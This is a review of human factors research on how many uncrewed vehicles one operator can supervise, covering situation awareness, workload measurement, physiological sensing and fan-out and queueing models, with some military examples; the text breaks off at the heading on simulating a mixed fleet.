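# Human factors evidence on one operator supervising many autonomous vehicles

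## What it means for one person to supervise many machines

In supervisory control, a person called the operator sets goals for an automated machine, watches how it carries them out and intervenes when something goes wrong, instead of moving the controls by hand. The machines in this report are mostly uncrewed vehicles: drones, ground robots, boats, and missiles that can change target in flight. Human factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, have spent several decades investigating how many of these vehicles one operator can supervise, what limits that number and how supervision fails.

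The idea goes back to remote manipulation in the 1960s. Someone on Earth moving a robot arm on the Moon by hand sees each movement seconds late and has to move, wait, look and move again. In 1967 William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described an alternative in which the human sends a goal and a computer beside the arm makes the small corrections. This also helped when there was no signal delay, because a gripper about to drop something must react faster than a distant person can.

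*Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), an essay from about 1985 that an Italian journal later reprinted, traces six stages of this development. At first a person does the work by hand. Displays and remote controls then come between the person and the work, followed by computers that present information, give advice and run parts of the task. In the last stage, one person supervises several processes, each with its own computer on site. Sheridan compared the supervisor to a boss with a human subordinate. This somewhat overstates the machine's abilities, because in his account its instructions were largely rules of the form "if this pattern, then this action". The supervisor has to handle whatever the rules don't cover, while a human subordinate can often fill a gap in an order.

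A pilot who flies one aircraft by hand corrects it from second to second and cannot look away for long. An operator who has sent five drones to five places has stretches of watching between short bursts of intervention, because the drones stay in the air by themselves, but two drones can need intervention at once. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, presents Sheridan's list of the supervisor's roles: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. How much the operator has to monitor and intervene depends on how good the planning and instruction were.

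### One cycle of the work

In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones, in varying order, that were inspecting the outside walls of five city buildings. The pilots wore a headset that showed a miniature three-dimensional model of the site, with a status board and a flat map beside it. The drones flew their inspection routes on their own for seven minutes, and the pilots stepped in when they saw a reason to.

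Suppose one of ten drones loses its satellite position between two towers. Until then the operator has been monitoring, which one pilot described as repeatedly running through a mental checklist of whether the drones were well spread, how many walls were nearly done, whether there had been a warning sound and how the batteries were. The operator then notices the alert and has to diagnose it by working out which drone it concerns, where that drone is and what is wrong with it. Locating the drone is difficult because one that has lost its position also appears in the wrong place on the model, so the pilots used the model to find its rough location and the camera to pinpoint it.

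Next the operator decides whether to leave the drone alone, give it a new route or fly it by hand. One of the pilots took manual control only for problems that the autopilot could not solve, such as a lost position, which called for flying the drone to more open space. Finally the operator checks that the drone has recovered and hands it back to the autopilot. The operator must also check the other nine drones, which nobody has been watching.

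The operator has to maintain situation awareness throughout. Most of this literature uses Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. Focusing on one vehicle can reduce awareness of the fleet. An early version of the FleetScape display centred on whichever drone the pilot selected, then followed it. This sped up the change to close control, but pilots complained that they lost the wider picture, and the designers replaced the feature with a gentler zoom.

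The levels can also move in opposite directions. When the number of drones increased from 5 to 15, the pilots' average score for knowing which buildings had drones at work rose from 0.65 to 0.80 (out of 1), while their score for knowing how many buildings had finished walls fell from 0.85 to 0.58. With 15 drones there is probably one at nearly every building, which would make the perception question easier. Six pilots are too few to put much weight on the exact figures, but the figures illustrate how a single overall score for awareness can hide opposite changes.

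Workload is the demand of the tasks relative to the mental and physical capacity of the person doing them, so the same fleet can be a light load for an expert and a heavy one for a novice. Definitions vary, however. *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness*, for example, defines workload as the sum of the amount of work, the time spent on it and the operator's own experience of it. Workload and awareness often move in opposite directions, but Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) found an exception in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*. Their participants monitored autonomous ground and air vehicles in hazardous conditions. Touch signals, with or without a visual display, raised participants' overall awareness compared with a visual display alone and did not increase their workload. Both results rest on the participants'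 own ratings, so the awareness result reflects how aware people felt, which may differ from how much they knew.

An operator supervising several vehicles has to switch between them, and people are slower and make more errors just after they change tasks, although a warning or a chance to prepare seems to help. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Squire and others (2006), built around a simulated game with robots, in which switching slowed responses by several seconds. In a missile-control simulation by Mary Cummings (2004), instant messages distracted participants from the main task and left them less aware of it when they returned. Interruptions appear to be most disruptive while a person is forming a plan or judging an outcome, which correspond to deciding and checking in the cycle above.

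### Why armed forces want to reverse the ratio

Most military drones still need more than one person each. Even the smallest can take up to six people to control and maintain unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the US military currently uses at least one trained operator per drone, who directs it constantly by remote control in all but the most basic tasks. At that ratio, an army that wanted to use thousands of drones would have far too few trained people to operate them. In 2010, Chen and colleagues already expected battlefields with hundreds of uncrewed vehicles, where a soldier would supervise several of them on top of other duties.

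Speed is another motive. In a system called Pasika, drones fly to an area and circle there until the operator assigns them targets. A Ukrainian operator told The Straits Times that the system had helped to stop massed assaults that might have been too fast for drones flown one at a time.

In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, opened a contest for software it calls an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The software is supposed to turn a plain-language order, stating the desired effects, limits, timing and priorities, into detailed commands for a mixed group of vehicles. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, the contest offers prizes of up to $100 million and eliminates weaker entrants in rounds, and evaluators consider whether each entry lightens the operator's workload. The defense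 department plans to publish results after the contest ends.

The figure of six people includes maintenance, so such software might save less labor than one would expect. A better interface might let one person direct ten drones, but somebody still has to charge, repair and launch them.

### Four meanings of "one operator controls N vehicles"

Published figures for the number of vehicles per operator vary widely. Chinese state television has shown a system called Atlas, whose command vehicle reportedly manages up to 96 drones, and compared it to one person flying 100 kites on a single string. Most pilots in the FleetScape experiment preferred 5 to 10 vehicles. "Controls" can mean steering each vehicle, assigning tasks to each one, assigning tasks to groups, or approving a plan that a machine has made, so these figures should not be treated as high and low estimates of the same quantity.

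Manual steering hardly scales to more vehicles. FleetScape lets a pilot fly only one drone by hand at a time, while the others continue their routes, return home or hold position. In practice, a pilot in charge of ten drones therefore steers one, while the other nine can operate without manual control for a while.

An operator who assigns each vehicle its tasks chooses destinations or targets and leaves the flying to the machine. In a simulation by Cummings and Guerlain (2007), summarised by Chen and colleagues, participants redirected missiles in flight while messages interrupted them, and could manage 16 before their performance declined. Earlier studies of air traffic controllers had produced a similar figure of 17 aircraft. But under time pressure, participants often picked a missile that was only adequate for the target, so the number of missiles handled does not fully measure how well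 they performed.

Assigning tasks to groups of vehicles gives the operator fewer things to command. *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* reports an experiment in which participants found three drones manageable and more than six challenging, in part because the interactions among the drones multiplied. Three drones form 3 pairs, six form 15 and ten form 45, so the number of pairs grows faster than the number of drones, but more slowly than the exponential growth the paper describes. Software that grouped the drones into teams took over some of this coordination, and participants could manage the behaviour of a team instead of each member. In a small combat example from the Ukrainian firm Swarmer, the operator uses one scout drone to find a target, and two bombers then engage it automatically, so the operator may be making only one decision for all three drones.

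When a machine makes the plan, the operator has to read and judge it. Depending on the level of automation, the machine may wait for approval or go ahead unless the operator objects. The difficulty depends more on how complicated the plan is and how long the operator has to review it than on the number of vehicles or groups. Chen and colleagues cite a simulation by Olson and Sarter (2001) in which airline pilots, short of time, often failed to detect conflicts before they consented, especially when the automation did more than they expected. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe their own company's system, which coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft while a human sets the limits and approves consequential actions. The software's ability to coordinate 200 aircraft doesn't show how many decisions a person can properly review.

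The FleetScape site illustrates the difference with N fixed at ten drones. Its five buildings have 18 walls to inspect in total.

| What "controls" means | The operator's work | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Steering each | Fly one drone by camera while nine look after themselves | Any other drone that cannot safely wait |
| Tasking each | Set and revise ten routes | More drones, and routes that cross |
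| Tasking groups | Give five orders, one for each building | More groups, and drones that drop out of their group |
| Approving a plan | Read one allocation of ten drones to 18 walls, then accept or reject it | A complicated plan and little time to read it |

Real systems mix these kinds of control. DIU's orchestrator would take an order for a group and work out the details itself, and the operator is also approving a plan if he sees those details before the vehicles move. Operators also switch between kinds of control when something breaks. An operator comfortably tasking five groups may suddenly have to steer one drone out of trouble, and if two drones are in trouble at once, the second has to wait. The number of machines one person can supervise while everything works may therefore be too high when something breaks, which is when the operator matters most.

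In the late 2010s, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began to promote mosaic warfare, a concept for a force made of many small units that can combine in different ways during a fight. Human commanders would decide what the force should achieve, and machine control would choose the units and assign their tasks. Commanders would then spend much of their time giving tasks to groups of units and approving machine-made plans, so it matters to them how well people do this work.

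### What kinds of evidence there are

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. An experimenter can change the number of vehicles or the reliability of the automation, hold the rest constant, and measure the effect on the operator, which is the best way to establish cause. Measures of workload and awareness help to explain the result and may reveal strain before performance drops. But the experiments are less realistic than actual operations, because a seven-minute session is too short for boredom to set in and a simulated drone crash kills no one. One of the FleetScape pilots said that in the real world five drones would be comfortable and ten would be pushing it, but that fifteen was something "I only do in a simulator". Much of the laboratory work also predates 2020 and used simple or scripted automation, so its numbers may not apply to more capable systems.

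Predictive models extend experimental results to untested cases. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009) set out to predict how changing the vehicle team or the system design would affect overall performance. Some models estimate fan-out, the largest number of vehicles one person can supervise while keeping performance acceptable. Designers can use such models to compare systems before building them, but the accuracy of the predictions depends on the accuracy of the measurements and assumptions behind them.

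In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) first asked how many systems one operator could handle. They found that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 efficiently. Over the series of studies, their interest shifted to how best to share missions among several operators and systems.

Field trials add weather, real radios and people who have other jobs to do, but there are usually few trials, and the organisers choose the conditions. Demonstrations by developers deserve even more caution. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* points out that everything public about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and experts close to the state. The claim that Swarmer has run tests with up to 25 drones comes from the company itself. Even if the numbers are accurate, we can learn little from them about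 what the operator understood or could have stopped.

Unlike experiments, records from systems in use cover real work with real consequences, but under conditions that nobody controlled. Chen and colleagues cite a 1994 finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board that in nearly two-thirds of aviation accidents resulting from faulty human decisions, the pilots had failed to revise their flight plan. This is good evidence that people stick to plans for too long, but it cannot show how often they do so, because accident files leave out the flights on which a pilot kept to a bad plan and landed safely.

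## How workload and spare capacity are measured

Performance alone doesn't show how close an operator is to the limit, because a fleet may run equally smoothly whether its operator has plenty of time or is working at full capacity and will fail at the next alert. Researchers can also ask operators about their workload, give them a second task, record how much of the time they are busy, or take physiological readings. These methods sometimes produce conflicting results for the same person.

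### Ratings

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, their effort and their frustration, and researchers combine the six ratings into one score. The TLX is inexpensive to use and can detect differences in workload between kinds of vehicle. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants rated monitoring a drone as more work than monitoring a ground vehicle. Hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, and the ground vehicle from eight positions at one height.

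A single workload score for a whole session can hide a short period of overload, and it comes too late for anyone to help, so some researchers ask for ratings during the task. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied two people who took turns commanding a swarm in a DARPA field exercise. About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate five kinds of workload (cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical), along with stress and fatigue, from 1 to 7. To keep the interruption short, the experimenter eventually said only the commander's name and a word such as "cognitive". Ten minutes is still a long gap between ratings, and people differ in what they count as workload. One commander attributed 35% of the overall load to vision and 25% to thinking, while the other attributed 20% and 40%.

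Ratings can also depend on what the person has just done. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. When the swarm had just shrunk by two drones, they tended to rate their workload the same as, or higher than, when its size had not changed. When it had just grown by two, they tended to rate it the same or lower. The researchers think that effort lingers after a harder clip. Alternatively, people may give a number close to their last one unless the change is obvious, which would make their ratings lag behind their actual workload.

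Questionnaires about workload and situation awareness also overlap. Wang and colleagues cite a study of licensed control-room operators in which ratings of how much attention a situation demanded and how much the operator could supply varied with TLX ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort. Ratings of understanding varied separately. If a study uses questionnaires for both workload and awareness and finds that awareness fell as workload rose, the two measures may partly overlap.

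### Secondary tasks

A secondary task is an extra job that the operator does only when the main one allows. If people do it well, they probably have capacity to spare. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, describes an experiment that used this method with 48 people at Brigham Young University in 2010. In the harder version, participants supervised 14 simulated robots that searched for bombs and mines. A "commander" asked them a question in a chat window every 12 or 13 seconds, with four or five meaningless messages for each real question. People working in pairs answered 42% more questions than people working alone. They also rated their mental activity 36% lower and their time pressure 27% lower, so the two measures agreed in this case.

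Answering questions takes attention away from the robots, so the experiment ends up measuring a busier job than the one of interest. Participants also decide for themselves how much the questions matter. Whetten and colleagues gave no points for answers, which they later thought might have been a mistake, since someone who ignored the chat would look overloaded. Reading a question also takes the operator's eyes off the map, so spoken questions might reveal spare capacity that written ones miss.

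### Utilisation and the 70% rule

Utilisation is the share of mission time in which the operator is busy. An operator who handles 20 requests of 45 seconds each during a 30-minute mission is busy for 15 minutes, so utilisation is 50%. Software can calculate this from logged actions without interrupting the operator. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) points out that utilisation closely resembles the ratio of interaction time to mission time, which connects it to estimates of fan-out.

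A common rule of thumb holds that performance degrades once utilisation passes about 70%. Researchers usually credit it to the missile-retargeting experiment by Cummings and Guerlain (2007) and to older models that treated air traffic controllers and other supervisors as servers in a queue. The queueing argument is easy to reproduce. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random and vary in length, and the average wait before the operator starts on one is

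wait = handling time × u / (1 − u),

where u is utilisation. With a handling time of 45 seconds, the average wait is 45 seconds at 50% utilisation, 105 seconds at 70%, three minutes at 80% and almost seven minutes at 90%. Waits grow quickly somewhere around 70%, but nothing in the formula breaks at that point. How much waiting is acceptable depends on the vehicle. A drone that can hover safely for ten minutes might tolerate an operator at 90%, and one flying towards a wall might not tolerate an operator at 50%.

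Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) provide better evidence for the general trend in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*. They had 74 people supervise a simulated team of different uncrewed vehicles, and found that vehicles waited longer for attention when utilisation was high. Adding this relationship to their computer model made its predictions for other vehicle teams more accurate. This supports the idea that busier operators are slower to notice vehicles that need them, but it doesn't show that the limit is 70%. That figure is a reasonable warning level for designers, but each system needs its own test because 70% isn't a property of people in general.

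Utilisation counts every busy minute equally, although choosing a new target is harder than confirming a route. A log of clicks does not record watching or thinking, so an operator studying a confusing map may be counted as idle.

Low utilisation isn't necessarily safe. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, a 2018 review, reports that both very low and very high workload can degrade performance. In underload, a task demands so little that the person's attention drifts. This is hard to detect because an operator makes few visible errors when little is happening, and a low workload rating could come from someone relaxed and alert or from someone who has stopped paying attention. Experiments have to create underload deliberately. In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), participants had to reset gauges that went out of range, which happened once in the underload condition,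 five times a minute under normal load and 15 times a minute under overload.

### Signals from the body

Sensors can take readings continuously without asking the operator anything. *Investigating mental workload-induced changes in cortical oxygenation and frontal theta activity* adds that they may show a change before performance suffers and that they don't depend on how honest or self-aware the person is. But every signal also responds to things other than workload.

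| Signal | Usual change as mental load rises | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate variability (differences in the time between beats) | Falls | Stress, breathing, physical effort |
| Pupil size | Grows | Light, emotion |
| EEG (electrical activity at the scalp) | Slow theta waves at the front of the head strengthen, and alpha waves often weaken | Muscle movement, poor electrode contact, drowsiness |
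| Near-infrared imaging (light that tracks oxygen in the brain's blood) | Oxygenated blood increases at the front of the brain | Head movement, blood flow in the scalp |

Researchers have not settled on the best signal for measuring workload. *Investigating Methods for Cognitive Workload Estimation for Assistive Robots*, which used a driving simulator, found that pupil size predicted workload better than the other signals tested, and that combining signals added little. But in *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications*, where 14 people each worked with three simulated drones, heart signals gave the best results, alone or combined with EEG and eye tracking. *Electroencephalographic Workload Indicators During Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (Fernandez Rojas, Debie and colleagues, 2020) compared many candidate measures within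 EEG, including theta, alpha and beta waves and several ratios between them, recorded while participants flew a drone that herded a swarm of ground robots.

### The Heard and Adams algorithm

Jamison Heard and Julie Adams developed an algorithm that estimates several kinds of workload at once and can detect underload as well as overload. Adams and colleagues used it on the swarm commanders, in these steps:

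1. A chest strap records heart rate, heart rate variability, breathing rate and posture. A microphone picks up the operator's voice, and a separate meter measures noise in the room.
2. For each signal, the software takes a 30-second window and calculates the mean, the variance and two measures of whether the signal is rising or falling.
3. A separate neural network estimates each measured component. The cognitive network uses heart rate, heart rate variability and noise; the physical one uses heart rate, breathing and posture; the auditory one uses noise; and the speech one uses the voice. The software updates the combined estimate every five seconds.
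4. A model of the task supplies the visual component. The commanders wore virtual reality headsets, which left no room for the researchers' eye tracker.
5. The software combines the components with equal weight and rescales the result to run from 0 to 100.
6. A score of 25 or below counts as underload, 60 or above as overload, and anything between as normal.

If the measured components contribute 30 points and the visual model adds 8, the total is 38. The largest total in the underlying model is 70.4, so the score is 100 × 38 / 70.4, or 54, which is normal. If the measured components rise to 35 points, the score becomes 61 and the operator counts as overloaded. The visual model's contribution stays at 8 even if the operator is suddenly searching a crowded display, which is a serious gap because the job consists largely of looking at a screen.

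The networks were trained on data from a laboratory task that simulated supervising a remotely piloted aircraft. Their training targets came from IMPRINT Pro, a modelling program that assigns each activity a workload value (a conversation, for example, gets 4.0 for speech) and adds up the values over time. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* calls such values "pseudo ground truth". The algorithm therefore learned to reproduce the program's workload estimates, and the threshold of 60 matches the program's own threshold for overload. Neither the estimates nor the threshold establishes that a particular operator will start to fail at 60.

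### When the measures disagree

One swarm commander's own ratings and the algorithm's estimates moved in opposite directions over a busy morning. At 10:43, the commander's ratings came to 39 out of 100, while the algorithm's average for that minute was 61, which counts as overload. By 11:55, the ratings had risen to 53 and the estimate had fallen to 45. The two scales aren't calibrated to each other, so the opposite movement matters more than the gap at 10:43. The commander said afterwards that the swarm had performed well.

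The sensor readings may have been misleading. The physical component was 63 at 10:43, which was too high for how active the commander was. Adams and colleagues suspect that stress and fatigue had raised the commander's heart and breathing rates. But the ratings could also be wrong, because the commander was busy working out which vehicles were still active and may have had little attention left for judging workload.

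Performance and workload ratings can also diverge in a controlled experiment. Hunt and colleagues found that adding or removing two drones shifted people's workload ratings but had little effect on their accuracy. When the number changed by eight or more, accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases, but the ratings no longer shifted. *Using machine learning methods and EEG to discriminate aircraft pilot cognitive workload* describes a flight simulation by Blanco and others in which some of the 21 trainees showed higher workload on EEG without flying worse. They may have been working harder to keep up, and performance measures alone would not show that extra effort.

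### Accuracy on new people

A workload sensor is much less useful if it works only on the people whose data trained it. In the experiment with three drones, software trained and tested on the same person distinguished high from low workload with 75% accuracy. That figure was considerably lower under a stricter test that accounted for when the data were recorded. Under the stricter test, accuracy on people whose data were not used in training was 59.8%. Guessing would be right about half the time if both levels were equally common.

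*Multimodal Classification of Cognitive Workload Using Eye-Tracking, ECG, and Head Motion Data* reports a better result from 26 simulated military missions with autonomous systems. Its best model sorted workload into low, moderate and high with 86% accuracy on people it was not trained on. The model's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and here weights each level equally, was lower at 0.78, so it probably did worse on the less common levels. The researchers also adjusted the signals to each participant's own range, so a new operator would presumably have to wear the sensors for a while before the software could do the same.

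It is unclear how far this accuracy would carry over to one person supervising many drones, which involves doing several tasks at once. Pušica, Mijović and colleagues (2025) reviewed EEG studies in *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types* and found that the best models were significantly less accurate when people did several tasks at once and researchers defined workload by the amount of work.

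Software can also achieve high accuracy without reliably measuring an operator's workload if it has learned to recognise task difficulty instead. *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (2026), which had 11 participants and did not involve fleets of drones, used the labels "easy" and "hard" to describe the task, not how loaded participants felt. A system trained on these labels could correctly identify a hard task but misjudge the workload of an expert who finds it easy.

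### Why spare capacity is worth having

In the Brigham Young experiment, adding a second operator created spare capacity but improved results only slightly. Each person in a pair actively controlled over a third fewer robots than someone working alone. A pair found about 30 mines on average, compared with 28 for a single operator, probably because the remaining mines were hard to find.

Whetten and colleagues then simulated a task that could use spare capacity. Each robot needed the operator for a tenth of the time, so ten robots would fill the operator's time. A robot's performance rose steadily while the operator attended to it and fell steadily otherwise. An operator with ten robots could return to each one only when its performance had fallen to its minimum, but an operator with five could return earlier and raise it further. Total performance peaked when half of the operator's time was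 free, so five robots achieved more than ten. Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one operator with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20% for communication overhead.

The simulation's settings partly explain why the effect was so large. A fully loaded operator left each robot when its performance had reached only 0.1 on a scale that runs to 1, so extra attention could improve it a great deal. Robots that already work close to their best would gain much less. The researchers acknowledge that the 50% figure depends on their assumptions, and they left out errors and any loss from switching between robots. Still, the simulation shows that the largest number of robots a person can keep going may be larger than the number that gets the most work done.

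## Models that predict how many vehicles one person can supervise

The simplest model for estimating fan-out is a single fraction, while the most elaborate ones simulate a mission event by event.

### The fan-out formula

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to acceptable performance. Suppose every vehicle in a fleet runs for 10 minutes and then needs one minute of attention. Each cycle lasts 11 minutes, and the operator spends one of them on that vehicle. The other ten minutes are enough for ten more vehicles with the same needs, so the operator can supervise 11 altogether. In general,

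FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1,

where FO is fan-out.

The result depends heavily on what performance counts as acceptable. If designers let a drone drift further off its route before anyone has to correct it, neglect time might rise to 20 minutes and fan-out to 21, even with the same drone, operator and interface. *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, 2009) adds that missions can have different goals, such as visiting as many targets as possible or keeping the operator's workload low. The formula has no term for either goal.

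It also requires perfect scheduling. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) lists three assumptions: vehicles ask for help one at a time and get it immediately, the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs attention, and the operator always attends to the right vehicle. One operator can supervise eleven vehicles only if they need help in strict rotation, one every minute, which keeps the operator busy 100% of the time. Capping utilisation at 70% lowers the figure to 0.7 × 11 = 7.7, or seven whole vehicles, even if no vehicle ever has to wait.

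### How Olsen and Wood measured the terms

Later writers usually credit this formula to Dan Olsen and his colleagues at Brigham Young University. But Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested a slightly different one because neglect time proved hard to measure. At first they put a simulated robot in a random place, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than people left robots alone in practice. People redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and gave them short, safe goals when they didn't trust them to solve problems on their own.

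They therefore used activity time (AT), which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command, and defined fan-out as FO = AT/IT. If a robot keeps working while the operator deals with it, activity time equals NT + IT and the two formulas agree. If it stops during the interaction, as a factory robot does during setup, activity time equals NT and fan-out is lower by one.

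Olsen and Wood measured fan-out by giving people far more robots than they expected anyone to use and counting how many were active on average. Adding robots until performance stopped improving would have taken many runs at every fleet size. Interaction time was even harder to measure because much of it consists of thinking, so they calculated it by dividing activity time by fan-out. They called the result "interaction effort" to avoid claiming that it was an exact time.

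One of the three terms comes from the formula itself, so the formula cannot be tested directly. But it implies that robots of differing ability should require the same effort if people control them through the same interface, and this can be tested. Eight people raced for prize money to find ten targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available and an obstacle density of 35%.

| Robot | Average number active | Activity time | Calculated effort |
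|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plans a path around obstacles nearby | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |

The differences in effort were not statistically significant, which fits the formula, although eight people might be too few to reveal a modest difference. A smaller screen that required scrolling raised the effort by 25% to 46%. When the researchers reduced the obstacle density to 22%, the average number of path-planning robots in use rose from 5.1 to 9.1. A fan-out figure therefore depends on the task as well as on the robot and its interface.

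Interaction time also seems to grow with the size of the fleet. When the bouncing robots moved more slowly, people could keep more of them active (4.4 at the lowest speed, compared with 1.6 at the highest), but each robot also took more effort (3.5, compared with 2.5). Olsen and Wood attribute this to the extra work of monitoring the robots, choosing one and remembering what it was doing. If they are right, using an interaction time measured with two robots will overestimate fan-out for a larger fleet.

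Surplus robots can also make performance worse, because people don't always ignore them. Olsen and Wood had expected that having to ignore them would not matter for comparing interfaces. Crandall and colleagues describe a simulated search and rescue mission in which people lost any vehicle still inside a maze when time ran out. People collected the most objects with about six vehicles, and they lost more vehicles as team size grew. Someone with eight vehicles could have left two outside and done about as well as with six, but the average participant sent more than six into the maze within the first minute.

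### Adding the time that vehicles wait

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, drop the assumption that help is immediate. A vehicle may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. They add these two delays together as wait time (WT) and revise the formula:

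FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

With a neglect time of 10 minutes, an interaction time of one minute and an average wait of 1.5 minutes, fan-out is 10/(1 + 1.5) + 1 = 5. Without the wait, it is 11.

The revised formula counts a vehicle's waiting time as if it used up the operator's time. This is reasonable when the operator is idle because they have missed a problem. It is harder to justify when vehicles are queuing, because the operator is then working on another vehicle, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. The ratio is perhaps more useful as a measure of the share of time a vehicle performs acceptably. In the example, each vehicle works for 10 minutes out of every 12.5, or 80% of the time.

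Faster controls may also help less than designers hope. Cutting interaction time from 60 seconds to 12 would raise the original formula's estimate from 11 vehicles to 51. But if vehicles still wait 1.5 minutes on average, the revised estimate rises only from 5 to about 7. At that point, an alert that is hard to miss would help the operator much more than a quicker way to enter commands.

### The test with four aircraft

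Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulator where each participant supervised four identical aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes automatically. Participants revised the plans when threats or targets changed, and with most versions of the scheduling display they also had to arm and fire the weapons. There were four versions of the display and 12 participants, so only three people used each version. Nine participants had some piloting experience. Everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

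The software inferred the type of each wait from mouse clicks. It recorded a queueing delay when a participant finished with one aircraft and went straight to another that was already waiting. It recorded a loss of situation awareness when an aircraft had a problem and the participant was doing nothing else. Delays from loss of situation awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing. They made up 72% of all waiting in the busier session, where the total also included the time participants spent solving each problem.

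Clicks don't show when someone is thinking, so participants may have spent some of the 264 seconds working out what to do. But the typical cases were fairly clear. Participants forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, or let one fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it.

When the researchers put the waits from the busier session into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. It fell by 36% even under management by exception, where the software armed and fired the weapons unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. This automation reduced the work of attacking a target, but the participant still had to notice when an aircraft needed a new route.

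One display recommended schedule changes to prevent busy periods later in the mission. Participants who used it became fixated on improving the schedule, and accepting a recommendation sometimes created a new conflict. In the busier session, they let several long queues build up towards the end, when difficult replanning problems arrived. According to Cummings and Mitchell, these participants were not effectively controlling even their four aircraft, and the revised formula reflected this while the original did not.

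Any wait lowers the estimate, so a fall was inevitable. The experiment showed how large the fall was and that unnoticed problems lowered the estimate more than queues did. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The waits came from a fleet of four and would presumably be longer with eight aircraft, so they can't simply be used in the formula for a larger fleet.

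### The operator as a server in a queue

Queueing theory can be used to calculate how much longer vehicles wait for the operator's attention as the fleet grows. The operator is like the only clerk at a counter, and the vehicles' requests are like customers in line. Nehme traces this approach to a 1968 model of pilots monitoring their instruments and a 1978 model of air traffic controllers.

The earlier formula for the average wait, which rises steeply near full load, comes from the simplest queueing model. In this model, requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute and each takes s minutes to handle, so utilisation is ρ = λs. W is the average wait before the operator starts on a request.

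1. A new request has to wait for all those ahead of it. If there are L of them on average, including the one in progress, then W = L × s. (This holds if handling times vary so irregularly that a half-finished request takes as long to complete, on average, as a new one.)
2. The average number of requests present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays, so L = λ(W + s).
3. Combining the two gives W = ρ(W + s), and therefore W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × s.

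This formula assumes an unlimited supply of customers, but a fleet has a limited number of drones. A drone that is already waiting can't send another request, so requests slow down as the queue grows. Engineers have a variant of the model for mechanics who look after a fixed number of machines. With an average neglect time of 10 minutes and an average interaction time of one minute, both varying at random, this variant gives the following results.

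| Vehicles | Operator busy | Average wait for attention | Vehicles working unaided, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 0.5 minutes | 4.4 |
| 8 | 66% | 1.1 minutes | 6.6 |
| 11 | 84% | 2.1 minutes | 8.4 |
| 15 | 96% | 4.6 minutes | 9.6 |

With 11 vehicles, the original fan-out, an average of 2.6 are waiting for attention or receiving it. Adding four more, for a total of 15, increases the number of working vehicles by little more than one. The simulation underestimates waits because its operator notices every request immediately.

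Both versions of the queue assume that requests are unrelated, but radio jamming or a sudden storm can put half a fleet in trouble at once, and the last vehicle in line then waits much longer than the average. Handling times may also depend on how busy people are. In an experiment by Nehme, people took an average of 24.4 seconds to search a camera image when they were busy 64% of the time, but 27.6 seconds with a different fleet that kept them busy 54% of the time. People may have hurried less when they were less busy, though Nehme cautions that the experiment was not designed to establish the cause.

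The assumption that people handle one task at a time is easier to defend. Nehme argues that it suits hard decisions such as replanning a mission. Models of driving, by contrast, often treat a person as several servers in parallel, since people can steer and watch the road at the same time.

### Simulating a mixed fleet

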